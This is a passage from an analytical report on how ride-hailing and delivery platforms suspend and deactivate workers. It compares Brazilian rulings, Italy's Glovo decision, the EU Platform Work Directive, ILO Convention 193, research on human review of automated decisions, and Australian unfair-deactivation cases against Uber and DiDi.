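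*O descredenciamento sumário de motoristas de aplicativo* (2025), a commentary in a Brazilian civil law journal, compares the ruling with state court decisions from 2022 and 2023, which had dealt with driver removals in different ways. The panel's ruling carries weight in later cases but does not formally bind other courts. The state court in Rio de Janeiro has accepted a test case on the subject, a procedure that produces a rule for lower courts in the state. A government bill before Congress when the panel ruled would have limited removals to cases of fraud, abuse or misuse of the platform. It would have guaranteed drivers a defence but left the details to the platform's terms.

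Brazilian judges have since cited the 2024 ruling in favour of platforms. In one case, a driver had received notice and used the internal review, but had no concrete evidence to rebut the platform's records. TJMG, the state court of Minas Gerais, likewise accepted Uber's system records and screens from its app as proof of what a driver had done. It reasoned that the whole relationship takes place through the app, so most of the evidence will be digital.

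The platform creates the records and chooses which ones to show the court. A screen showing "fraud confirmed" proves only that a person or program entered those words. The judge would need the trip data behind the entry, which a driver who has lost access to the app may be unable to get.

### What an inspector can find and a judge can order

Foodinho's denial about refused orders shows why inspection matters. If a single rider had sued, the company could have repeated the denial to the judge and produced a list of permitted reasons, and the rider would have had little evidence to challenge it. The authority, by contrast, could compare the denial with records covering thousands of riders.

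Outsiders can help to start such an inspection. According to *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, the authority confirmed what independent researchers had found by analysing the data that the Glovo app sends. Regulators elsewhere in the EU could also use the findings, but they would have to check how Glovo's software works in their own country.

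An inspection does less for a rider who has already lost an account. The Italian authority ordered better procedures for everyone, but it did not reinstate the 6,369 accounts or require anyone to re-examine them. A court can restore one driver's account and award lost earnings, and its reasoning may help others. The two remedies would work best together if a regulator that found a faulty procedure also required the company to reopen the cases it had decided that way. Foodinho, for instance, could have written to every rider it deactivated over reassignments.

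### How long a suspended driver can go unpaid

Suspending a driver before the hearing is defensible after a report of assault, but only if the hearing follows quickly. The Brazilian court set no general deadline for the hearing. The table applies waiting times from other places to a hypothetical Brazilian driver who earns 200 reais a day after costs.

| Time without work | Where the figure comes from | Lost earnings |
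|---|---|---|
| 2 days | China's draft deadline for a human answer to an objection | 400 reais |
| 6 days | Foodinho's period for riders to answer an accusation | 1,200 reais |
| 14 days | Seattle's normal limit for investigating egregious misconduct | 2,800 reais |
| 111 days | Median wait of reinstated drivers under Seattle's earlier system | 22,200 reais |

Two weeks seems close to the longest a driver should have to go without pay, and only for an accusation that takes time to investigate, such as violence. An allegation of account sharing rests mainly on data the platform already has, so a few days should be enough. The court's approval covers only serious conduct, which implies that a driver accused of something minor should be able to respond before losing work. But the platform first decides what counts as serious, and a driver who disagrees may have to sue.

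Delay also costs the platform very little. Suppose one in five suspended drivers is innocent and the platform pays 100 reais for a review, whether it happens today or in ten days. Waiting the ten days costs innocent drivers an average of 400 reais per suspension. The platform may even save money by employing fewer reviewers and letting a queue build up.

Requiring platforms to pay cleared drivers for the time they lost would encourage platforms to decide cases faster, but it would also discourage them from clearing drivers, since every reinstatement would cost them money. Back pay would therefore work much better if someone outside the company could overturn its decision.

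## The EU Platform Work Directive and the international labour standard

The workers in Amsterdam, Italy and Brazil relied mainly on data protection law, which was not written with deactivated drivers in mind. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers suspension and deactivation directly. It sets requirements that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted a treaty on the same subject. Both the directive and the treaty depend on people to correct the software's mistakes, which experiments suggest people do unevenly.

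### Articles 7 to 9: data and information

Article 7 bars a platform's automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting any data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. These limits affect what can count as evidence of fault. In DiDi's flat-tyre example, part of the case against the driver was that the data showed no trip to a repair shop. A European platform couldn't track a driver who had gone offline to get the tyre fixed, so it would not be justified in treating the missing trip as suspicious.

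The same article bans identifying a worker by comparing their biometric data with a database of people. This wording seems aimed at searches through many faces, so checking a driver's selfie against the driver's own photo may still be allowed unless national law forbids it, as the Italian authority found it did in Foodinho's case.

Under Article 8, a platform that assesses the data protection risks of its systems must ask workers for their views and give the assessment to their representatives. Article 9 covers what each worker must be told:

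- which kinds of decision the software takes or supports;
- the main factors it considers and their relative importance;
- the grounds on which the platform suspends or closes accounts, or refuses to pay for a job.

The platform must provide this information by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever the worker asks. A Glovo rider would learn that customer ratings make up a third of the score, though probably not the exact number of bad ratings that would lose them a shift. Workers can also take their ratings to another platform, which could help a driver with a long clean record start again after a deactivation.

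### Articles 10 and 11: a human decision, reasons and review

At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers. The staff who oversee the software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protects a reviewer whose manager thinks she clears too many drivers of fault. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by abandoning the system.

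The directive's central safeguard, also in Article 10, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any decision "of equivalent detriment". Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception for consent or contracts. It makes none for emergencies either, so a platform that wants to suspend a driver at midnight needs somebody on duty.

As worded, the directive would require a person to decide every block, even in trivial cases. Foodinho recorded about 148 blocks a day in 2022, many for reasons such as an expired document. A person would seem to add little when the only fact to check is a date. A warning a week before the document expires would help riders more.

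Article 11 sets out what happens next:

1. The worker can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority and training for the job.
2. If the platform restricts the account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
3. The worker, or a representative, can ask for a review. The platform must send a specific written reply within two weeks.
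4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't be corrected.

The words "or supported" close a gap left by the Amsterdam judgments, in which a driver lost the right to an explanation once Uber showed real human involvement. They also cover simple rules that most people would not call AI.

The two time limits conflict, because the deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the reply to a review request is due. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The reply is due by 24 March, but the deadline for correcting the decision was 15 March. Read literally, the rules require the platform to find its own mistakes without waiting for an appeal, which few platforms are likely to manage.

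A more serious weakness is that the duty to correct applies only when a decision "infringes the rights" of the worker, and a wrong decision may not do so. The directive has no just-cause rule, so if a contract lets the platform end it for any reason, a mistaken finding of fraud may not infringe any right, although the worker could argue that the data behind it was inaccurate. Article 11 is headed "Human review", but it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision.

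The Directive also requires that workers have access to impartial dispute resolution and that courts be able to order a platform to hand over evidence, including confidential evidence. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

### Self-employed drivers and smaller penalties

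Most of these rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The exception is Article 11, which excludes "business users", as defined by a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces. A business user is someone who offers goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary for purposes relating to their trade. A self-employed driver might seem to fit this definition, and would then lose the right to a review under the directive.

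Whether drivers fall under the marketplace regulation depends on the app, because the regulation covers only "information society services". In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that Uber's service connecting non-professional drivers with passengers was a transport service, but in 2020 it classed an app for licensed taxis as an information society service. So an Uber driver may well keep the right to review while a taxi driver on another app loses it. The taxi driver could still use the marketplace regulation, which requires reasons, an internal complaints system and usually 30 days' notice before termination.

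The directive also makes it easier to prove employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This presumption could help a deactivated courier more than Article 11, because many European countries require a valid reason to dismiss an employee, and the directive leaves those rules in place.

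The table shows how the protections apply to different penalties for a worker whom Article 11 covers.

| Penalty | Must a human decide? | Written reasons without asking? | Review on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or deactivation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal to pay for a job | Only if as harmful as a restriction | Yes | Yes |
| Small deduction or lost points | Probably not | Only if it affects an essential part of the contract | If the effect is significant |
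| Lower priority for orders or shifts | Only if as harmful as a restriction | Probably, if it cuts earnings substantially | If the effect is significant |

Software can therefore still deduct five euros from a courier's pay for a late meal. That is defensible for a single deduction, given the cost of a human check. It is harder to defend a score that gradually pushes a worker to the back of the queue, because no single step looks like a suspension. The directive does not protect passengers, since it covers only people who work through platforms.

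### Four countries on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian report based on work by the news site EUobserver. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Roughly ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

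Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. France was still writing its law, and its labour minister had said it would be late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes how the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had urged the government to produce a bill in time. The Bundesrat also suggested making delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Riders in Germany often have a contract with a subcontractor, which raises the question of who answers an appeal when the platform's software flagged the rider but another firm pays the wages. The directive requires equal protection for these riders but leaves countries to work out how to provide it.

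If Germany has not transposed the directive by 10 December 2026, a courier in Berlin who loses his account that day can't enforce Article 11 against the platform, because the Court of Justice has long held that a directive by itself imposes no duties on a private company. German judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't add a two-week deadline that German law doesn't contain. The courier still has his rights under the GDPR, which are narrower.

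The courier could also sue the German state. In *Francovich*, a 1991 case about Italian workers left unpaid by insolvent employers, the Court of Justice ruled that a country may owe compensation to people harmed by its failure to implement a directive. But to show that this failure caused his loss, he would have to prove that a review would have restored his account, which is hard when no review has taken place.

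The European Commission can take countries that miss a directive's deadline to court. It starts by sending a letter of formal notice, which gives the government two months to reply. It sent such letters over several other directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). On the day of the Platform Work Directive's deadline, the Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). Simet and Bacciarelli point out that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a directive protecting whistle-blowers. That judgment came more than three years after the whistle-blower directive's deadline, and such fines go to the EU rather than to the people who went without protection.

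Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, also reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing ones. The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to reduce protection, but they could give a different reason.

### The AI Act's later deadline

The EU AI Act treats software as high-risk if it uses AI to decide whether to end a working relationship, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. A company that uses such a system must assign people with the training and authority to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the people affected. The logs could be very important in an appeal because they might show what information the software had when it flagged a driver.

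These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a new start date of 2 December 2027 for systems of this type. On that timetable, a driver deactivated this winter can't rely on them.

The delay leaves other workers with less protection than platform workers have on paper. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that automated management carries risks outside platforms too. A warehouse employee whose shifts depend on a productivity score faces many of the same errors as a courier, but the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her.

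### The ILO convention

The International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Delegates rather than countries cast these votes, and each member state sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists Australia, Mexico, Spain and Indonesia among the countries in favour, the United States and New Zealand among those against, and the UK and Argentina among those that abstained.

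The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers all platform workers, whether or not they are employees, though a country can exclude limited categories where it faces special problems. Its rules on automated decisions resemble the directive's but are less strict.

| | EU directive | ILO convention |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those that software takes or supports | Those that software generates |
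| Who decides on suspension | A human being | No rule, but platforms need "appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews |
| Reasons for a suspension | In writing, by the day it takes effect | In writing, on request |
| Reply to a request for review | Within two weeks | Without unreasonable delay |
| Grounds for deactivation | No general just-cause rule | None that are discriminatory or otherwise unlawful |

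A platform could argue that the convention's right to review doesn't apply because software only "supported" a decision that an employee signed. The Amsterdam drivers spent years contesting much the same argument. The ban on unlawful deactivations adds little for a driver wrongly accused of fraud, because it leaves the definition of "unlawful" to national law.

Bot Populi, a site that covers technology and development, criticises the disclosure rules because platforms must say that they use automated systems and how far these affect working conditions, but not what data the systems use or what role people play in them. The ILO had planned to add a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but Human Rights Watch says delegates ran out of time to finish it.

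The convention is worded loosely because it has to work in countries with very different labour laws, including some where platform workers now have no right to an explanation. Even a review without a deadline would be an improvement for those workers.

A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) notes. Convention No. 193 comes into force 12 months after the second ratification. No country appears to have ratified it so far. If two countries did so now, it would take effect in December 2027. In Mauritius, unions met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report from the global union federation BWI.

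### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

A right to human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. No published experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers do so in driver deactivation cases, so the best evidence comes from other settings.

Some of the evidence on human review is discouraging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested classification that supposedly came from AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These were trained specialists looking at the evidence itself, and a platform's reviewer usually has far less training.

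People may defer to an earlier verdict whether it comes from a person or a machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The third group were civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice labelled as an algorithm's than identical advice labelled as a human expert's. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them more careful. If the first finding holds for platforms, an employee reviewing a decision would be no more independent when a colleague had made it than when software had.

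The most encouraging study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look up other records, so they had information that could cast doubt on the score.

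Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This suggests that human review of a platform's automated decisions is more likely to help when reviewers gather evidence the software didn't have.

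### Ben Green's criticism, and some replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green doubts that people can provide the oversight and argues that the policies themselves cause harm. An agency can adopt a poor algorithm and point to the human in charge as a safeguard, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on that employee instead of on whoever chose the software. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public approves it.

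The criticism applies fairly well to the directive. A platform can meet the human-decision rule with an employee who agrees with nearly every flag, at least until a court finds the review symbolic, as one in Amsterdam did in Uber's case. The directive does not require a platform to show beforehand that its reviewers catch mistakes.

One reply is that the Allegheny staff did catch the errors, so good oversight is possible under the right conditions. Another is that people in the process serve purposes besides accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including treating people with dignity, giving reasons and slowing a process down. A driver may value being heard even if the decision stays the same. That is a fair point about a dispute over a rating, but accuracy matters more than sympathy when a driver can't pay the rent.

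A third reply is to design the review so that people think before they defer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, or had to wait for its answer. They relied less on its wrong suggestions than people who received a suggestion with an explanation, although they disliked the designs that helped most. A platform could likewise hide the first verdict until the reviewer has read the driver's statement and written down a provisional view.

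### How many minutes an appeal gets

None of this works unless reviewers have enough time for each case. A proper review might take 25 minutes: two to read the appeal, five to check the trip records, eight to phone the driver, five to check one fact with someone else and five to write the reply. At that rate, a reviewer who spends six hours a day on cases can complete 14. The table shows how different review speeds would affect a platform that receives 700 appeals every working day and pays each reviewer €240 a day.

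| Minutes per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed | Cost per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | €2 |
| 10 | 36 | 20 | €7 |
| 25 | 14 | 50 | €17 |

In three minutes, a reviewer can do little more than read the file and agree with it. A 25-minute review costs about €15 more per appeal. If the longer review corrects one extra mistake in every 20 appeals, each correction costs €300, or three days' earnings for a driver who makes €100 a day. That is well worth paying to correct a permanent deactivation but far too much for a €5 deduction, so the platform should sort appeals by how much the worker stands to lose.

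The two-week deadline can make reviews worse if the platform employs too few reviewers. If 700 appeals arrive each day, 30 reviewers spending 25 minutes on each would complete 420, leaving 280. After three weeks, 4,200 appeals would be waiting, which is two weeks' work, and every new one would miss the deadline. The manager could hire 20 more reviewers or cut each review to 15 minutes, probably by dropping the phone calls first. Article 10 requires "sufficient human resources" for overseeing and evaluating automated decisions, but doesn't mention appeals or specify a number of staff.

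Reporting the average time per case would expose the worst practices, though a reviewer can take a long time and still be careless. A better test is to add old cases to the queue that the platform knows the software got wrong, such as those of drivers it later cleared. If reviewers with three minutes per case catch 20 of 100 such errors and those with 25 minutes catch 60, the platform knows how much the extra time helps. It could include the result in the evaluation it must give workers' representatives every two years.

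## Australia's tribunal for unfair deactivation

In Australia, a driver or courier can challenge a deactivation at the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, which can order the platform to restore the account. This gives workers a review by someone other than the platform, which an internal appeal doesn't provide, however much time its reviewers have. The right took effect on 26 February 2025 and covers "employee-like" workers, who are contractors that get their work through a digital platform.

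### Who can apply

The worker must have used the platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than A$183,100 a year, according to *Protections for employee-like workers*, a guide by the law firm Marsdens. The Fair Work Commission gives workers 21 days to apply and extends this only in exceptional circumstances. It charges a fee, but workers in serious financial hardship can ask for a waiver.

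The Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), known as the Code, sets two tests for working "regularly", and meeting either is enough. The worker must average 60 paid hours a month or do paid work on three days a week. Waiting time doesn't count. A student who does six paid hours of deliveries each Saturday and each Sunday works about 52 hours a month and meets neither test, though the Commission can still accept the work as regular.

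Workers have lost claims because of these limits. HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim* reports that in December 2025 the Commission dismissed an Uber Eats courier's claim because the courier lacked six months of regular work. A transcription worker lost because she couldn't show that she did "digital platform work". Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* suggests that a business may fall outside the scheme if its managers, rather than software, decide who gets the work.

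### Two ways for a platform to win

The Commission can order a remedy only if the deactivation was unfair *and* the platform broke the Code. The Code sets out four main steps:

1. The platform gives a written warning and a reasonable time to fix the problem. It can skip this step if it has reasonable grounds to suspend the worker immediately.
2. It sends a preliminary notice with the reason, and the worker can reply or ask for a discussion. The platform may suspend the account in the meantime.
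3. A human representative considers the reply, and the platform makes any further inquiries that the reply reasonably calls for.
4. The platform may then end the worker's access, but only for a valid reason that it believes, on reasonable grounds, has been established. A final notice must state the reason.

Valid reasons for deactivation include unsafe driving, fraud, abusive or sexual conduct, the loss of a licence, and breaking a reasonable requirement that the worker knew about. The list is open-ended, whereas Seattle's ordinance rules out certain reasons. The government amended the Code in June 2026, but the original version applied to the deactivations of Shahid Mansoor, Umair Ayyub and Mr Anwar described below.

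A deactivation is also not unfair if the platform proves serious misconduct, even if it ignored the Code. In *Hotak* (September 2025), a Full Bench of the Fair Work Commission, which hears appeals, held that reasonable suspicion is not enough. The platform must prove that the misconduct probably happened, and the Commission does not make grave findings lightly.

| | Relying on the Code | Relying on serious misconduct |
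|---|---|---|
| Notices and human consideration | Required | Not required |
| What the platform must show | It followed the steps and had reasonable grounds for its conclusion | The misconduct happened |
| If the passenger doesn't testify | The complaint may still supply reasonable grounds | The evidence may be too weak |

An innocent driver can therefore lose an unfair deactivation claim. If a passenger invents a plausible story and the platform follows every step before believing it, the deactivation may comply with the Code. The Code also treats a sufficiently serious complaint as established on reasonable grounds if the worker's reply doesn't give "adequate information" to address it, and a driver accused of a rude remark may be able to offer only a denial.

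### Shahid Mansoor and the missing accusation

Mansoor had driven for Uber for nine years when a passenger reported, on 29 May 2025, that he had masturbated during her trip. She inferred this from his movements, heavy breathing and use of tissues from the glove box, but had not seen him expose or touch his genitals. Uber suspended him that day, and its staff spoke to both of them. The staff found no sign that she habitually made false reports, and they also considered four complaints against him from 2018 and 2019.

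People seem to have made this decision, but they made a basic mistake. The preliminary notice cited two of the 2018 complaints and left out the one from May. It also offered Mansoor a discussion with someone from Uber Eats, though he said he had never worked for Uber Eats, so part of the message may have been standard text. He knew the general accusation from a phone call, and replied that he often touched his hair and beard and adjusted his seatbelt. He learned the details of what the passenger had said only when Uber filed its evidence with the Commission. Only then could he make the small point that he kept his tissues in the centre console.

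In *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission accepted that Uber could suspend Mansoor without a warning, given the danger to passengers if the passenger's report was true. But both of Uber's notices broke the Code. Uber also failed to prove serious misconduct, because the passenger did not testify and her untested account was "a fragile base" for such a finding. The Commission did not find that she had lied. It gave the old complaints little weight because Uber had closed them years earlier and brought no direct evidence of them.

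On 17 October 2025 the Commission ordered Uber to restore Mansoor's account within seven days and pay him A$6,073.23. He would have earned about A$16,833 on the app since his deactivation on 13 June, and the Commission subtracted the A$10,760 he earned from replacement work. The calculation left out the 15 days between his first suspension and the final notice, when he would have earned roughly A$2,000 at the same rate.

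Uber might have won if its notice had described the May complaint properly. It had interviewed both Mansoor and the passenger, so it could then have argued that it followed the Code and had reasonable grounds, without having to prove that the passenger was right. The scheme protects drivers much less when a platform follows a careful procedure but makes the wrong decision than when the procedure itself is careless.

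### Umair Ayyub's 85% rating

Ayyub, a courier in Canberra, had made more than 5,800 deliveries for Uber Eats, and the company had recorded no complaint about a defective order in any of them. It deactivated him in July 2025 because too many of his ratings were negative. Its software carried out every step up to and including the preliminary notice. Staff in the Philippines or India then assessed his reply, but they could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include his explanations about parking, traffic and deliveries to apartment buildings.

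A Full Bench ordered the driver's reactivation on 10 April 2026, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. The Bench held that deciding whether to deactivate someone under the Code requires weighing the relevant considerations, which only a human can do. Having an employee at the end of the process was not enough, as in the Amsterdam judgments on Uber, because the employee had to be free to take the worker's answer into account.

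The Full Bench also found that Uber Eats had applied its rating threshold unreasonably. The company required 85% positive ratings but didn't tell Ayyub until February 2025, and it then counted some ratings he had received before that date. It never disclosed the formula, which combined a running average with a separate 85% test on the last ten rated trips. Only 7.2% of deliveries received any rating, so collecting ten ratings would take about 140 deliveries.

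Ten ratings are also too few for a fair test. Eight positive ratings make 80%, so a courier needs nine to pass. If customers are satisfied with 90% of a courier's deliveries, comfortably above the standard, the courier would still fail about 26% of the time by chance. Ayyub's rating after his final warning was 85.7%, but earlier ratings kept his running average below the threshold. (That figure could mean as few as six positive ratings out of seven.)

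Uber Eats committed two further breaches. It waited five weeks to tell Ayyub about its decision, and its warnings said he could get help from "a person" without mentioning a union. That omission could hurt a worker's case, since Ayyub won with a barrister and the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) after two other workers, who represented themselves, had lost over the same threshold. But Mansoor represented himself and won, so a lawyer isn't always necessary. A lawyer probably matters more when the dispute is about how a rating formula works than when the platform has left the accusation out of a letter.

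### A win for Uber, and a loss for DiDi

Four passengers complained that a driver named Anwar had been rude and aggressive, and one complaint alleged suggestive remarks to two young women. Uber sent him a preliminary notice, considered his reply and deactivated him in September 2025. Reports of the case mention no automated decision. According to Fair Work Mate (2026), a website that summarises decisions, the Commission found that Uber had followed the Code, and it dismissed his claim. A Full Bench refused him permission to appeal.

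Anwar then went to the Federal Court, arguing that the Full Bench's digital file omitted documents that Uber had been forced to hand over. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that the court explained that such documents don't automatically become evidence. Anwar had used a large language model to prepare his submissions, and the court attributed his misunderstanding to it. The court dismissed the case without a full hearing and ordered him to pay costs because he had no reasonable cause to bring it.

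DiDi has lost at least one Australian case. A passenger accused a 66-year-old driver of racist behaviour in January 2026, and DiDi suspended him after he reported the incident himself. It permanently deactivated him 19 days after the trip. The Commission found that DiDi had not complied with the Code and ordered his reactivation, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026).

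### Passengers who don't testify

The Commission's hardest question is how to treat a complaint when the passenger does not attend the hearing. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes a driver whom three passengers reported within four months for speeding while using his phone. He denied it and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. Uber said its data showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone.

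Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to reactivate the driver. None of the three passengers had testified, and Crawford thought it conceivable that all of them had taken a dislike to the driver. He also did not have enough raw driving data to accept Uber's reading of the speeds, and Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to respond properly.

If one trip in 2,000 leads to a false report of dangerous driving, a driver who completes 1,000 trips in four months has about a 1.4% chance of getting three or more false reports. That makes Crawford's explanation unlikely for any one driver, but about 290 of every 20,000 innocent drivers would get that many. Three complaints are a good reason to suspend someone and investigate. Uber holds the speed data, which should then help settle the matter. The full GPS trace could show whether the car held 89 km/h for a minute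 or the figure came from one stray reading, and whether the car was on the road with the 40 km/h limit or on a faster one beside it.

Uber appealed and asked the Commission to suspend the order. It argued that Crawford had relied on the driver's credibility without hearing the evidence live, and had ignored the risk of revealing who complained. Its head of safety, Nicole Ashcroft, said companies need to be free to respond to genuine safety complaints and repeated signs of bad conduct, and called on the government to change the law. In Mansoor's case, Uber also argued that passengers might stop reporting misconduct if they could be called as witnesses.

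The TWU, which represented the speeding driver, blames Uber's procedures. Its national secretary, Michael Kaine, called for "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms" and said Uber had contradicted itself about its own data.

Uber's concern about witnesses is reasonable, especially in sexual misconduct cases, where accusations need the strongest evidence and passengers may be least willing to testify. But the Code already lets a platform suspend a driver immediately, act on reasonable grounds, and withhold details that could endanger someone. In both Mansoor's case and the speeding case, Uber had not told the driver enough about the accusation. When a case depends on a passenger's testimony, the Commission could perhaps question the passenger by phone and withhold her name from the driver.

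### How many claims, and how long they take

There seem to be no official totals for settlements, dismissals or reactivations under the scheme, but Fair Work Commission case numbers give a rough count of applications. One filed on 24 April 2025 is number 53 for that year; Mansoor's, filed on 30 June, is number 141; and one against Uber Eats, filed on 30 December, is number 384. If the Commission numbers applications in order, workers filed about nine a week from late April to the end of December. The number of workers is slightly lower than the number of applications, because the driver in *Hotak* filed twice.

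The overall success rate can't be worked out from published decisions, because many disputes end earlier. Kaine wrote in Owner Driver that the union's lawyers had been working to get dozens of workers reactivated before a hearing. In the case filed on 30 December, Uber Eats restored the account after 52 days and did not contest that the deactivation was unfair, but the worker still had to seek an order for lost pay. The worker could do so because *Hotak* had established that the Commission can make orders even after reactivation. Otherwise, a platform could avoid an order for lost pay by restoring the account just before the hearing.

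Contested cases take much longer. Mansoor waited 126 days from his deactivation to the decision, and Ayyub waited 276, both longer than the 111-day median under Seattle's earlier system. Delays could get worse, since the Commission's total workload was predicted to grow by more than 70% over the three years to mid-2026, according to an email published by Australia's employment department, DEWR.

### What an outside decision adds

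At the hearing, Mansoor learned the details of the accusation, which Uber had not given him. Ayyub's case also revealed information useful to other couriers that Uber had no obvious reason to publish, including the five matters reviewers could consider and the tiny share of deliveries that customers rated. A ruling on a formula can help everyone the formula affects, so nine months of legal work is easier to justify than it would be for one courier.

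A platform ordered to reactivate a worker must restore the same access and at least the same status or ranking as before. But the Commission can't award compensation instead of reactivation, so it must either reactivate the worker or provide no remedy. This is awkward when the worker no longer wants to work for the platform, or when the Commission has found a serious procedural fault but still has doubts about safety.

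Even identifying the right company to name can be difficult, and a driver with 21 days to apply can hardly be expected to know which it is. HR Legal (2025) describes a decision in a driver's favour that the Commission later revoked, at both sides' request, because it was unclear whether the Uber company named in the case or its American parent operated the app.

Legal help is easier to get for workers who were union members before they were deactivated. TWU's *FAQ unfair deactivation protections* (2025) says the union will cover their legal costs. A driver who joins after losing an account would have to pay for legal help, find it for free or do without.

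Smaller penalties mostly fall outside the scheme. A suspension can count as a deactivation, but the law treats certain short suspensions as not unfair. A A$5 deduction, a lost bonus or a lower place in the queue for orders would not usually count unless it amounted to a loss of access. The tribunal is also poorly suited to a dispute over A$5 because a case may take months. The gap matters more for a courier whose score gradually reduces the number of orders they are offered. That courier could lose more income than Mansoor recovered, even if the platform never closed the account.
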